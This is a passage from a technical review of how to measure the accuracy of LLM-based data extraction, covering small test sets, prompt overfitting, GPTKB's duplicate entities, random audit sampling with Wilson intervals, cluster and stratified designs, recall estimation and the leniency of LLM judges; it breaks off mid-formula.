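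Small models trained for the task are often better than large ones at returning nothing when the document holds no answer. Recski and colleagues' own 150-million-parameter model left 60 of the 100 chunks blank, and 65% of the words it extracted were relevant. But it found only 45% of the relevant words, compared with 73% for Mistral Small with the broader prompt. Ma and colleagues used a small model and sent only the doubtful cases to a large one, which raised F1 by an average of 2.4 points over the small model alone.

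Kumar's remedy is to have GPT-4o read each invoice twice. In the first reading, the model is asked for every field by name, and in the second, it is asked to list the values that stand out in the document. If a value appears only in the first reading, the model may have made it up because it was asked for that field. Kumar added the second reading to a system that ranks values by how far a user can trust them. The error rate among the values kept, averaged over all possible cut-offs, fell from 6.5% to 4.3%. The test had only 267 fields and did not separate absent fields from misread ones. In principle, comparing the readings can also expose a grounded error, for example when the model takes a different number from the invoice as the total each time.

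## Errors that a small test set cannot show

The fifth premise was that the test set is large enough to show the errors that matter. Suppose an extractor makes a certain mistake in one document per thousand, for example because one hospital writes its dates in an unusual order. The chance that a random test set of 200 documents includes this mistake is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18%. By the rule of three, a test set needs about 3,000 documents to have a 95% chance of including it. In a million documents, the mistake will occur about 1,000 times.

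Most users would accept a thousand errors in a million documents, but there are usually many kinds of rare mistake. Suppose there are 50, each affecting one document per thousand, and together about 5% of the corpus. A test of 200 documents will contain about ten errors, which is enough to estimate the overall error rate roughly. However, those ten errors will be of only about nine kinds, and the other 41 kinds won't appear. If the owner then revises the prompt until it makes no mistakes on the test, the test score rises to 100%, but the error rate on the corpus may fall only from 5% to 4%.

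### Choosing a prompt on the test set

Many people develop an extractor by trying a prompt, looking at the mistakes, revising the prompt, and keeping the version with the highest score. Even if nobody looks at the mistakes, keeping the best version makes the score too high. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 90%. On 200 passages, most will score between 86% and 94% by chance, and the best of the 20 will score about 94% on average. The excess is smaller if the prompts tend to fail on the same passages, as similar prompts do.

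Mitra and Mahmud (2026) measured this in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* on tasks such as legal classification and mathematics. GPT-5 revised the prompts of two smaller models over up to three rounds, and a program kept the revision that scored best on a validation set. In the 17 runs that ended with a revised prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation items and 5.2 points on test items that GPT-5 had not seen. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at recognising hearsay evidence rose by 12 points on the validation items but fell by 2 on the test items. The validation sets had only 14 to 32 items, so the results of single runs are noisy, and in a few runs accuracy rose more on the test items than on the validation items.

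In a separate trial, GPT-5's accuracy on the test items was 95.3% when Mitra and Mahmud gave it those items as feedback and 73.4% when they withheld them. Correcting a prompt until it handles all 200 test passages can inflate measured accuracy in much the same way.

A revised prompt can also score almost the same as the old one but produce different mistakes. In the hearsay test, GPT-4o-mini got one more item wrong after the revision, but 17 of its 49 answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. What the owner had learned about the old prompt's errors was then partly out of date.

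Other recent experiments found similar gaps. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by ten examples on a new set of 120. In *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026), scores averaged about 0.094 lower on new data than on the data used to choose a variant. The variant with the best score when chosen, 0.872, scored 0.755 on the new data, below the median. Tuning can still be worthwhile. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports that the tuned prompt raised the score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 tasks used to choose it.

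None of these experiments tested extraction. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* did, and found no gap between development and test accuracy. A model filled in forms from the notes of cancer patients with an accuracy of 83.6% on the development data and 83.8% on the test data. The size of the gap probably depends on how many prompts people try and how many examples they use to choose between them.

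The usual protection is to set aside some annotated passages and not look at them until the prompt is final. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated review, points out that every change to the prompt requires a new validation, and that a model update also invalidates the old one.

### Test items in the training data

A score can also be too high because the model saw the test items and their answers during training. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each had four possible answers, and nothing in the task revealed which was right. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks. Each copy's accuracy was about 25% on tasks whose answers it had not seen, the same as guessing, and 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on the others. The gain was about as large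 when Singh reworded the tasks, so searching the training data for exact copies of a test can't rule out the problem.

Extraction should depend less on memory, because the passage contains the answer. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, tested whether models that label names in news sentences rely on memory. They replaced the labels for people, places and organisations with arbitrary letters, and average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points. The models therefore didn't need the familiar label names, but they could still have relied on memory, because a model could learn from the examples that "B" means a person and still remember which names belong to people.

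*Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) tests for leakage more directly on 60 news documents, 27 of which appeared too late for the models to have seen them in training. GPT-5 got 86.7% of the fields right on those 27, compared with 80.0% on all 60, and accuracy didn't fall for Claude or Gemini either. The sample is small and the newer documents may have been easier, but leaked test items seem to be a smaller problem for extraction than prompt tuning is. An owner can avoid leakage by annotating private documents.

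### Errors between records

Comparing a record with its document can reveal all the errors described so far. But some errors appear only when records are compared with each other. For example, if one document mentions "methotrexate" and another uses its abbreviation, "MTX", an extractor may copy both names correctly. A program that counts drugs by name will then count two instead of one.

A small test set is very unlikely to reveal errors that involve a conflict between two documents, because it has to include both. A random sample of 200 documents from a corpus of a million has about a one in 25 million chance of containing a particular pair. Even if the corpus contained a million conflicting pairs, the sample would include only 0.04 of them on average.

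The GPTKB project shows what these errors look like in a very large database. It extracts facts from a language model's memory. The program first queries the model about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then about each person, place or thing named in the answers, and so on. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). Because the facts do not come from documents, GPTKB gives no evidence of how accurately a model reads a document. But anyone who combines millions of extracted records faces the same problem of deciding which names mean the same thing.

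*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a knowledge base whose first version had 788,000 relation names, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf". A program that merged similar names reduced these to 567,000. Duplicate subjects also remained. The river Elbe had five entries, three giving its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. Of 318,000 facts about marriages, only 8,000 appeared in both directions, so a search for one spouse could find a marriage that a search for the other would miss.

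*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the same method with a stronger model. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) changed the method for the next version so that the program decides, while building the database, whether each new name refers to something already in it.

| | Version 1 | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 |
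|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Facts | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| People, places and things | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Relations before merging | 788,000 | 936,000 | Merged during construction |
| Relations after merging | 567,000 | 381,000 | 207,633 |
| True / false, automatic check | 31% / 7% | 75.5% / 19.5% | 92.8% / 0.5% |
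| True / false, check by hand | – | 75% / 14% | 94.5% / 2% |

Merging also introduces errors. In version 2.0, Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases in which the program had treated two different names as referring to the same thing, and nine were wrong. One combined GSettings and dconf, two related but distinct pieces of Linux software. In another sample of 100 merges, where the names were identical, two were wrong. One combined two Italian noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga who lived about a century apart.

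Before the full run, the model that decides which names to merge had been right in 99 of 100 test cases. That result isn't directly comparable with the sample that had nine errors, because the test also included names that should have stayed separate, while the sample contained only merges of different names. Still, a user who expected one wrong merge in a hundred would have underestimated the error rate for merges of different names.

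More cautious merging would avoid some of these errors but leave more duplicates. To estimate how many duplicates remained, Hu and colleagues picked 100 entries at random and checked the 20 most similar names for each. They found a duplicate for five entries, although this search can't find duplicates whose names look very different. Merging can't fix every relation either. Version 2.0 includes the relation "distanceToDresden", whose name contains part of the fact.

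The accuracy figures in the table do not show how much the facts improved between versions, because the checks also changed. For version 1, the judge was a Llama model that read five short search results per fact. It called 61% of the facts plausible, meaning the results neither confirmed nor contradicted them. For version 2.0, the judge could write its own searches and saw a description of the subject written by GPT-5.1. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that without this description, the share judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0%, and the share judged false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%.

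The choice of judge affected the share of facts judged false even more. In a comparison without the descriptions, Llama-4-Scout, which used fixed search queries, judged 19.9% of the facts false. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own queries, judged 1.7% and 1.4% false. Much of the drop from 19.5% in version 1.5 to 0.5% in version 2.0 could therefore come from the new way of checking. The manual checks suggest a real improvement, but they covered only 100 and 200 facts.

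All these checks tested one fact at a time, so the measured accuracy would be the same if every fact, true or false, appeared five times under different names.

### Records that never reach the database

A user can't see what the extractor left out. Some of the best evidence of this loss comes from datasets of materials recipes, which chemists extracted from papers before large language models were common. For *Dataset of Solution-based Inorganic Materials Synthesis Recipes Extracted from the Scientific Literature*, Wang, Kononova and colleagues (2021) started with about four million papers and found 189,553 paragraphs on making materials in solution. To avoid errors, they kept only the 28,749 paragraphs (15%) from which their program could build a complete chemical reaction.

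A chemist checked 100 of the finished records, and F1 was above 90% for most fields. Wang and colleagues also examined 100 paragraphs that had produced no reaction. In 36 of them, the text didn't name all the ingredients or products, so a human expert couldn't have built the reaction either. In the other 64, the program had failed. If these 100 are typical, the program lost about 103,000 usable paragraphs and kept only about 22%. The F1 scores don't reflect this loss because they were measured only on finished records.

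Many surviving records were also incomplete. *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found that over 98% of the records in this collection lacked essential details such as the heating temperature or duration, as did over 92% of those in an earlier collection of recipes that heat solid ingredients together. Each field can still have a high F1, because a blank field isn't an extraction error if the paper doesn't give the value, and a single missing detail can make a recipe incomplete.

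Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to build a new collection of 17,667 recipes. Eight experts reviewed only ten of them, giving average scores of 4.7 out of 5 for correctness and 4.2 for completeness. A fault that affects one recipe in ten has a 35% chance of not appearing in a sample of ten.

Sun and David (2024), in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*, examined the possible uses of the two older collections, which Sun had helped to build. For the solid-state recipes, F1 was 93% for chemical compositions alone, but 51% for all attributes of a recipe together. Coverage was also very uneven, with recipes for 58% of the known combinations of two metals with oxygen but only 13% of those with sulphur. Sun and David could not explain the poor coverage of sulphur compounds. They warn that predictions for materials in such gaps would probably be unreliable,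 and that a user who didn't examine the data wouldn't know.

Models trained on the recipes explained roughly half of the variation in heating temperatures and 30% of the variation in heating times (on a logarithmic scale). Sun and David attribute these weak results mainly to chemists' tendency to reuse published recipes, rather than to extraction errors. For example, 80% of the recipes for one family of superconductors use barium carbonate, which requires long baking. Even a model trained on perfectly extracted recipes would have learned to recommend it, although the best-known member of that family forms in 25 minutes with barium peroxide.

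### How sorting and filtering concentrate errors

People usually sort a database or search it for something specific rather than reading records at random, and the records they see this way can be much worse than average.

Suppose a company extracts the amounts from one million invoices, and 99.9% are correct. In the other 1,000, the extractor dropped the decimal point, so $1,234.56 became $123,456. About 100 invoices really are for more than $100,000, and a fifth of all invoices are for more than $1,000, so about 200 of the wrong amounts will also be above $100,000. An auditor who asks for all invoices over $100,000 gets about 300, and two thirds of those amounts are wrong. The total of all the invoices is about 10% too high, while the median hardly changes. A random check of 200 records would most likely have found no errors.

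This is how the contracts wrongly valued at $34 million could have stood out in a list of the most expensive ones.

A search for a rare category can return mostly wrong results even when the extractor seldom makes mistakes. Suppose 200 of a million invoices are for helicopter hire. If the extractor finds all 200 but also wrongly assigns one in 2,000 of the others to that category, the search returns about 700 invoices, of which about 500 are wrong. Noise accumulated in rare-language collections of web text for the same reason.

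GPTKB gives a poor answer to a simple query for the members of the Eurozone. When the program identified things only by their names, the database listed 365. Version 2.0 lists 30, which is at least nine too many, since the Eurozone has only 21 members. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to the difficulty of separating countries from their governments. The database contains these extra entries even though a person judged 94.5% of a random sample of its facts to be true.

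A statistical analysis also selects from the data by using only certain fields. *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline* describes extraction from over two million notes on more than 6,000 patients with lymphedema, a chronic swelling. The final accuracy was above 90%, but according to the paper, the links between two treatments, pneumatic pumps and compression wraps, and patients' outcomes would have been less reliable if the researchers had not specifically checked those two fields. A high average accuracy across all fields would have been little help to a study of the pumps if the pump field was wrong.

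Unusual records can also be the most valuable. Sun and David learned more from the odd recipes in their collection than from the models trained on all of it. One paper described making a compound of strontium, iron and molybdenum in two steps, because the usual method left an impurity. They found 20 more recipes that used a similar approach. These recipes led to the hypothesis that solid ingredients react two at a time, which later experiments supported. The collection stored an identifier for each paper, so Sun could read the original and see that the odd recipe was a chemist's deliberate choice rather than an extraction error.

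## Estimating precision by checking a random sample

In the running example, people can measure precision on the corpus without writing an answer key for a million passages. They can check a random sample of the 24,650 extracted records, called an audit sample, against their source passages. If 19% of the records are correct, a sample of 200 will contain about 39 correct ones, which is enough to show that the 97.9% precision from the test doesn't apply to the corpus.

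### Drawing and judging the sample

The owner first freezes the output, because an audit's result applies only to the version audited. A program then picks records with a random number generator, so that each has the same chance of selection. The first 200 records in the file may not represent the whole output, since they may all come from one journal, and neither may the 200 that look most suspicious. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) shows how much the choice of cases can affect measured precision. In one experimental condition, a program that automatically scores the behaviour of language models had a precision of 66.7% on 81 difficult cases and 95.8% on 24 representative ones.

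A person judging a record needs to see its source beside it. *Comparability in the public olfactory record* (Rovai, 2026) prints each extracted value next to its source sentence. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) shows the whole abstract with the relevant words highlighted. A single sentence is quicker to read, but a reviewer who saw only that sentence would miss an error like the one in the investment report described earlier, where an amendment 27 pages later replaced the value in the table.

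A precision estimate depends on how much of a record must be right for the record to count as correct, so written rules have to define this. *Can LLMs Predict Polymer Physics Just by Reading Synthesis and Processing Prose?* (2026) reports an audit of 120 records of material properties. All 120 named the right sample, 94.2% had the right value, 94.2% had the right unit and 90.8% had the right property, but only 84.2% had everything right.

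Even with rules, two people won't always agree. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) reports an audit of records from companies' financial disclosures in which two readers chose the same label for 83 of 100 randomly drawn items. If the labels are "correct" and "incorrect", that much disagreement could put two readers' estimates of precision up to 17 percentage points apart. Readers should work separately, like the annotators of a test set, and report how often they disagreed.

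People may also accept an answer too readily once they have seen it. In *ORCHID* (Arróyave, Saal and Shin, 2026), an expert reviewed a model's readings of phase diagrams, which show the forms a material takes at different temperatures and compositions. The expert saw the model's reasoning and accepted 92 of 93 proposed answers, although these came from difficult cases. For another 48 diagrams, the expert answered without seeing the model's answer, and the two answers matched for 45. Two of the three disagreements were only about notation, so this is weak evidence of a bias. Still, hiding the model's answer takes little effort where the task allows it.

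### Faithful to the document or true in the world

The audit rules have to specify whether a correct record is one that matches the source document or one that is true. If a case report wrongly attributes a rash to methotrexate, an extractor that returns methotrexate and rash has matched the report, but the record is false. A model can also produce a true record that doesn't match its source, for example by silently replacing a misprinted date with the right one from its training data.

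Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, count a fact as correct if it agrees with the real world, and they ask annotators to confirm it in several sources where possible. That suits a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people and things that other programs use to answer questions. GPTKB's facts have no source documents, so annotators can only check whether they are true. For an extractor, this definition would count mistakes in the documents as the extractor's own, and nobody could tell from the score whether to replace the model or the documents.

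Rovai separates the two questions in the database itself. Each value has a date, the sentence it came from, and a note that the claim comes from the extraction program, not the source's author. Two data sets conflict on whether one molecule has any smell, and the database keeps both claims.

Some audits don't check whether a value is faithful to the whole document. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a system that extracts plant and animal traits, each with a supporting quote. The audit checked only whether the quote supported the value, and a quote can support a value that the document corrects on the next page. The quote supported the value in all 100 sampled records, but one of the system's developers did the judging, and the sample left out four troublesome traits that had a separate audit.

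### What a sample can rule out

Suppose that 170 of 200 records are correct. The precision in the sample is 85%, but a different 200 would give a slightly different figure, so the owner should report an interval. The standard textbook version, the Wald interval, goes 1.96 standard errors to either side of 85%, which gives 80.1% to 89.9%. It takes the standard error from the sample's own precision. The Wilson interval instead considers each possible true precision, calculates the standard error for that value, and includes the value if the sample's result is within 1.96 standard errors of it. With p for the share correct in the sample, n for the sample size and z = 1.96, its limits are

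(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 170 of 200 this is (0.8596 ± 0.0504)/1.0192, or 79.4% to 89.3%.

The two methods hardly differ here, but they differ a lot when the sample has few errors or none:

| Correct in the sample | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72.2% to 100% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% |
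| 170 of 200 | 80.1% to 89.9% | 79.4% to 89.3% |
| 39 of 200 | 14.0% to 25.0% | 14.6% to 25.5% |

Ten correct records out of ten therefore rule out only a precision below about 70%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an audit of this size. A clinician checked ten facts that a system had extracted, one from each of ten medical consultations, and found that the passage quoted for each fact supported it. The system had extracted 1,833 facts in total, and the result is compatible with about 500 of them being unsupported.

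The Wald interval is especially risky for someone who keeps checking records until the interval is narrow enough. Marchesin and Silvello (2024) illustrate this in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy* with an example picked from a real run. A user wants a margin of error of at most five percentage points on a graph that is 90% accurate. The first 30 facts happen to be correct, so the Wald interval shrinks to zero width, and the user stops and reports 100% accuracy.

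The 95% is how often intervals computed this way would contain the true precision over repeated samples, not the probability that this particular interval contains it. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (2025) proposes Bayesian intervals, which do give that probability but depend on an assumption about which precisions were plausible before the sample was checked.

The sample size needed is about z²p(1 − p)/e², where p is a guess at the precision and e is the chosen margin of error. For an expected precision of 90%, a margin of five percentage points takes about 140 records, two points about 860, and one point about 3,500. The size of the output barely matters unless the output is small. Mackenzie, Kesavan and colleagues (2025), in *Canary in the Mine*, wanted a margin of six points for data extracted from disciplinary rulings against engineers. The formula gives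 96 rulings, which would be enough even for a million, but they had only 387 in total, which reduces the number to 77.

### Several records from one document

The Wilson formula assumes that each record is drawn independently, which is true if a program picks 200 at random from the whole output. But reading a long document to check one record is slow, so auditors often choose documents first and check several records from each. Records from the same document tend to be right or wrong together, because they may share a bad scan or a misread column heading, so checking another record from the same document adds less information than checking one from a new document.

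The design effect measures this loss. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, which goes back to the statistician Kish in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of records per document, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike those records are. ρ is 0 if records from the same document are no more alike than records from different documents, and 1 if each document's records are either all right or all wrong. Suppose the owner checks 200 records, ten from each of 20 documents, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 records give about as much information as 54 records from different documents. If 85% are correct, the interval is 73% to 92%, compared with 79% to 89% if all 200 had come from different documents.

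A ρ of 0.3 is plausible. *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured 0.258 for a different kind of cluster, language models' answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much precision as 407 independent ones.

Checking only one record per document avoids the problem, and Arróyave and colleagues did this with their 48 diagrams. But it can bias the estimate, because a document with one record has as much influence as a document with a hundred. Suppose one document has 90 records, half of them correct, and another has ten, all correct. The precision over all 100 records is 55%, but averaging the two documents' precisions with equal weight gives 75%.

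### Sampling by cluster and by stratum

Weighted cluster sampling removes this bias by selecting each document with probability proportional to its number of records. In the example, the expected estimate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%, which is correct. In the two-stage version, the auditor checks only a few randomly chosen records from each selected document, so one long document doesn't take up all the auditing time.

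Gao and colleagues introduced these designs for knowledge graphs, where a cluster is all the facts about one subject. To check a fact about Michael Jordan, an annotator first has to find out whether the entry refers to the basketball player or the computer scientist. The annotator can then quickly check other facts about him, such as his college and date of birth. In a trial, checking 50 facts about 11 subjects took much less time than checking 50 facts about 50 subjects. The best designs reduced the annotation time for an evaluation by up to 60%.

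Martinelli and colleagues used the method to estimate how many of 11,184 automatic entity links in abstracts about the gut and the brain were correct. Entity linking matches a name in a text to its entry in a standard vocabulary. They divided the links by the type of thing named into five strata, which are groups that the auditor samples separately. One stratum held diseases and another held bacteria and microbiomes. Within each stratum, links for the same wording formed a cluster. A program repeatedly picked a stratum and then a cluster, each with a probability proportional to its size, and experts checked up to five links from the cluster. After the experts had checked 2,749 links, the estimated accuracy was 91.5%, with a margin of error of 4.7 points.

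The experts took 13 seconds to check a link if the previous one had the same wording and 25 seconds otherwise. Checking all the links took 797 minutes, and Martinelli and colleagues estimate that it would have taken 1,125 minutes in random order, so clustering saved 29% of the time. But this compares samples with the same number of links, not the same margin of error. By the standard formula, a simple random sample of about 130 links would also have had a margin of 4.7 points, and the experts could have checked it in under an hour.

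Clustering can't explain such a large difference, since even one link from each of the 1,044 sampled clusters would have given a margin of about 1.7 points. The reported margin therefore looks too wide. For bacteria and microbiomes, the accuracy is 97.9% plus or minus 10.8 points, so the interval extends past 100%. Marchesin and Silvello had criticised the Wald interval for this fault two years earlier. The two-stage design is still useful when documents are long, but it's worth first calculating how much work a simple random sample would take.

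Stratifying also lets the owner learn where the errors are. In the running example, suppose 5,000 of the 24,650 records come from passages with a word such as "induced" or "caused", and the other 19,650 don't. The owner checks 100 records from each stratum and finds 84 and 3 correct. Because the strata differ in size, the owner weights each stratum's precision by its number of records, which gives an overall precision of (5,000 × 0.84 + 19,650 × 0.03)/24,650, or 19.4%. The owner could now keep only the 5,000 records and have a much cleaner database.

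Stratifying the sample also lets people check more of the doubtful records. For *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026), researchers checked all 51 records on which two automatic graders disagreed, all 12 that both had flagged, and a random 49 of those that both had accepted. All 49 were correct, although by the Wilson formula up to 7% of the accepted records could be wrong. The share correct among all 112 checked records would underestimate the precision of the whole data set, because doubtful records are overrepresented in the sample.

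A language model can help form the strata. In *LLMs as Stratification Signal*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello grouped facts by what several models predicted about them, which reduced the cost of the audit by 11% to 54%. People still judge the sampled facts, so a wrong prediction makes the strata less useful but doesn't bias the estimate.

### VERDICT and the smell data

An audit can also show that a new collection is better than the test suggested. *VERDICT* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns drawings of molecules in scientific papers into machine-readable structures. Four programs read each drawing. If at least three agree on the structure, it goes into the top tier, and if only two agree, into a lower one. The system discards the rest.

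Guan and colleagues first tested it on 263 journal drawings with known answers. They then ran it on a collection of open-access articles, which gave 6,146 structures and had no answer key. A chemist who didn't know which tier each structure came from checked two samples. Each sample had 200 structures, 100 from each tier.

| Tier | Precision on the test drawings | Precision in the new collection | Wilson interval |
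|---|---|---|---|
| At least three agree | 98.5% | 99.5% (198 of 199) | 97.2% to 99.9% |
| Two agree | 71.8% | 95.8% (183 of 191) | 92.0% to 97.9% |

Someone who relied on the test would have thrown away the lower tier, about half of the collection, although nearly all of it was right. Guan and colleagues conclude that their agreement rules are conservative outside the journals they tuned them on. But on the test drawings, a program required an exact match with the known structure, while the chemist compared structures by eye. The new collection also has many small molecules, which may be easier to read. These figures leave out ten structures that the chemist couldn't judge, nine of them in the lower tier. If those nine count as errors, the lower tier's precision is 91.5%.

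The intervals are valid for these 6,146 structures because the samples were random. They are probably too narrow for new articles, since the structures come from only 476 articles.

The audit also revealed an error that the system's filters had missed, where the output repeats the same small fragment instead of describing one molecule. A search then found 20 such errors among 6,320 structures, all in the lower tier. The chemist's samples had about a 71% chance of including at least one, so the discovery was partly luck. Once people know what an error looks like, a program can often find every other case of it, which takes much less work than checking a larger sample.

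Rovai's audits were far smaller. The project gathered public data on smells and the chemicals that cause them. It used text patterns, not a language model, to extract laboratory settings from descriptions of experiments. One extractor collected the sequence of oven temperatures used in gas chromatography, a technique for separating the compounds in a vapour. In the first audit, 7 of 12 records were correct. Rovai rewrote the extractor, drew a fresh sample and found 11 of 12 correct. After another change, 10 of 14 records in a third sample were correct. One of the errors came from the phrase "the total run time was 50 min", which the extractor recorded as a 50-minute hold at the oven's final temperature.

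Without the fresh samples, Rovai would have quoted the 92% from the second audit for a version that scored 71%. But the samples are too small to rank the versions. The Wilson intervals for the first and second versions, 32% to 81% and 65% to 99%, overlap considerably, although Rovai considers it established that the second was better.

However, a dozen records can be enough to reject an extractor. Another extractor looked for the names of internal standards, compounds that chemists add to a sample for calibration. It returned candidates for 138 studies, but only 4 of the 12 audited were compounds. The other eight were fragments of text such as "and vortexed" and "see below". The interval for its precision runs from 14% to 61%, and even 61% would be too low, so Rovai withdrew the extractor and released none of its output.

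### Looking for what the extractor missed

An audit of the output can't measure recall, because the output doesn't include the records the extractor missed. Some of these are in documents from which it returned other records, and an auditor who reads the whole document will find them. The rest are in documents from which it returned nothing.

When most documents contain something to extract, recall is easy to measure. Mackenzie and colleagues read all 77 sampled rulings in full and listed every article of the engineers' code that the accused had violated. The extractor had found all of them, so its recall was 100%. Its precision was 91.9%.

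In the running example, the extractor returned nothing from 975,350 passages, and about one in every 3,900 of them contains one of the 250 pairs it missed. Suppose the owner reads 1,000 of these passages at random and finds no missed pair, which is the most likely result. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the passages, or about 2,900, could still contain one. Even if the owner knows that 4,750 of the returned records are correct, the owner can conclude only that recall is at least 62%, when it is really 95%. Estimating the number of missed pairs to within 20% would take a random sample of about 270,000 passages, more than a quarter of the total.

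Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied the same problem for the removal of illegal or abusive posts. In their simulation, a keyword filter searched 1.7 million comments for toxic ones. It classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but found only 33% of the toxic ones. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of those it let through.

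To estimate the number of missed comments with less manual checking, they trained a classifier to score every comment that had passed the filter, and divided the comments into strata by score. They then checked a few comments from each stratum and used the results to decide where to check more. Strata that mix toxic and harmless comments need the most checks, while a few are enough where nearly all the comments are alike. At best, this halved the number of comments that people had to read. A poor classifier would make the method less efficient but wouldn't bias the result, because people make the final decisions.

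Stratifying helps less when missed records are very rare, because the stratum with the lowest scores is usually huge and could contain many missed records even if a sample from it has none. In *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of research on the heat that cities release, a language model rejected 2,343 papers. The researchers checked 90 of its high-confidence rejections and 60 of its medium-confidence ones. Nine of the 150 looked relevant enough to need a full reading, so the researchers went through all the remaining medium-confidence rejections. They accepted the high-confidence rejections without further review, because the upper limit on the share of relevant papers among them was about 4%. If that group contained 2,000 papers, 4% would be 80 papers, which is substantial compared with the 580 that the review had provisionally included.

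Another option is to run several systems and check what the others found that the first one missed. Suppose that, in the running example, a second extractor has the same error rates as the first and makes independent mistakes. On the 975,350 passages without output, it finds about 238 of the 250 missed pairs and returns about 19,500 false ones. People then read about 83 passages for each missed pair they find, instead of about 3,900.

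If the two extractors tend to miss the same pairs, this method makes recall look higher than it is. Eckmann, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Directed?*, guarded against this when they compared 11 tools that check whether papers report details such as randomisation or shared data. They ran the tools on 1,500 randomly chosen papers. A person settled disagreements without knowing which tool had given which answer. When all the tools agreed on a paper, the researchers accepted the answer, but for each detail they also read 100 such papers to estimate how often the tools were all wrong.

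Pooling is most useful when the systems work in different ways. One of the details was which participants a study had included or excluded. Some papers give this in a flow chart, which only a tool that analysed images could detect. The tools that read text usually found it when it was in the text. The best single tool had an F1 of 0.91, and the combination scored at least 0.95. Pooling two language models would probably help less, since they often make the same mistakes, as in the abstract screening described earlier.

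## Checking outputs with a second model and correcting the totals

Checking records by hand is slow. For *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two people each spent six hours checking the names marked in 500 Luxembourgish sentences. At that speed, one person would need about 300 hours to check the 24,650 records in the running example. Many people therefore use an LLM judge, which costs far less, and report precision as the share of records it accepts.

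### How judges go wrong

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the correct records and 30% of the false ones. It would accept 93.7% of the records that the extractor returned on the test set, which is close to the 97.9% that are correct. On the corpus, where only 19.3% of the records are correct, it would accept 42.5%. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but a much larger share of the records from the corpus are false, and it accepts 30% of those.

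Models used as judges tend to be lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that they are good at accepting correct outputs but poor at rejecting wrong ones, and that a vote among several judges doesn't solve this. In *OSReward* (2026), judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The verdicts depended far more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots. An extractor's explanation could mislead a judge in the same way, so it is safer to show the judge only the record and its source.

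A judge can also make the same mistakes as the extractor, as the two models in the abstract screening often did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared mistakes are more common among models that are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the design-effect formula in the previous section, ten such judges give about as much information as three or four independent ones. In that study, however, judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider, so using a judge from another company is a simple precaution that may not help much.

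LLM judges are worse at noticing missing facts than added or altered ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error. The judges ranked the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Ties counted as half, and random guessing would score 50%. The paper's explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to check.

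Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. Two versions of this procedure flagged 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the complete notes. For extraction, listing the facts first amounts to running a second extractor, so using a judge to measure recall doesn't avoid the work of extracting the data again.

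### Subtracting the judge's average error

A biased judge is still useful if people measure its bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to do this, building on a method from survey statistics called the difference estimator. The judge scores a large random sample of N records. People check a smaller random sample of n records, which the judge also scores. Let f be 1 if the judge accepts a record and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the same for the person. Then

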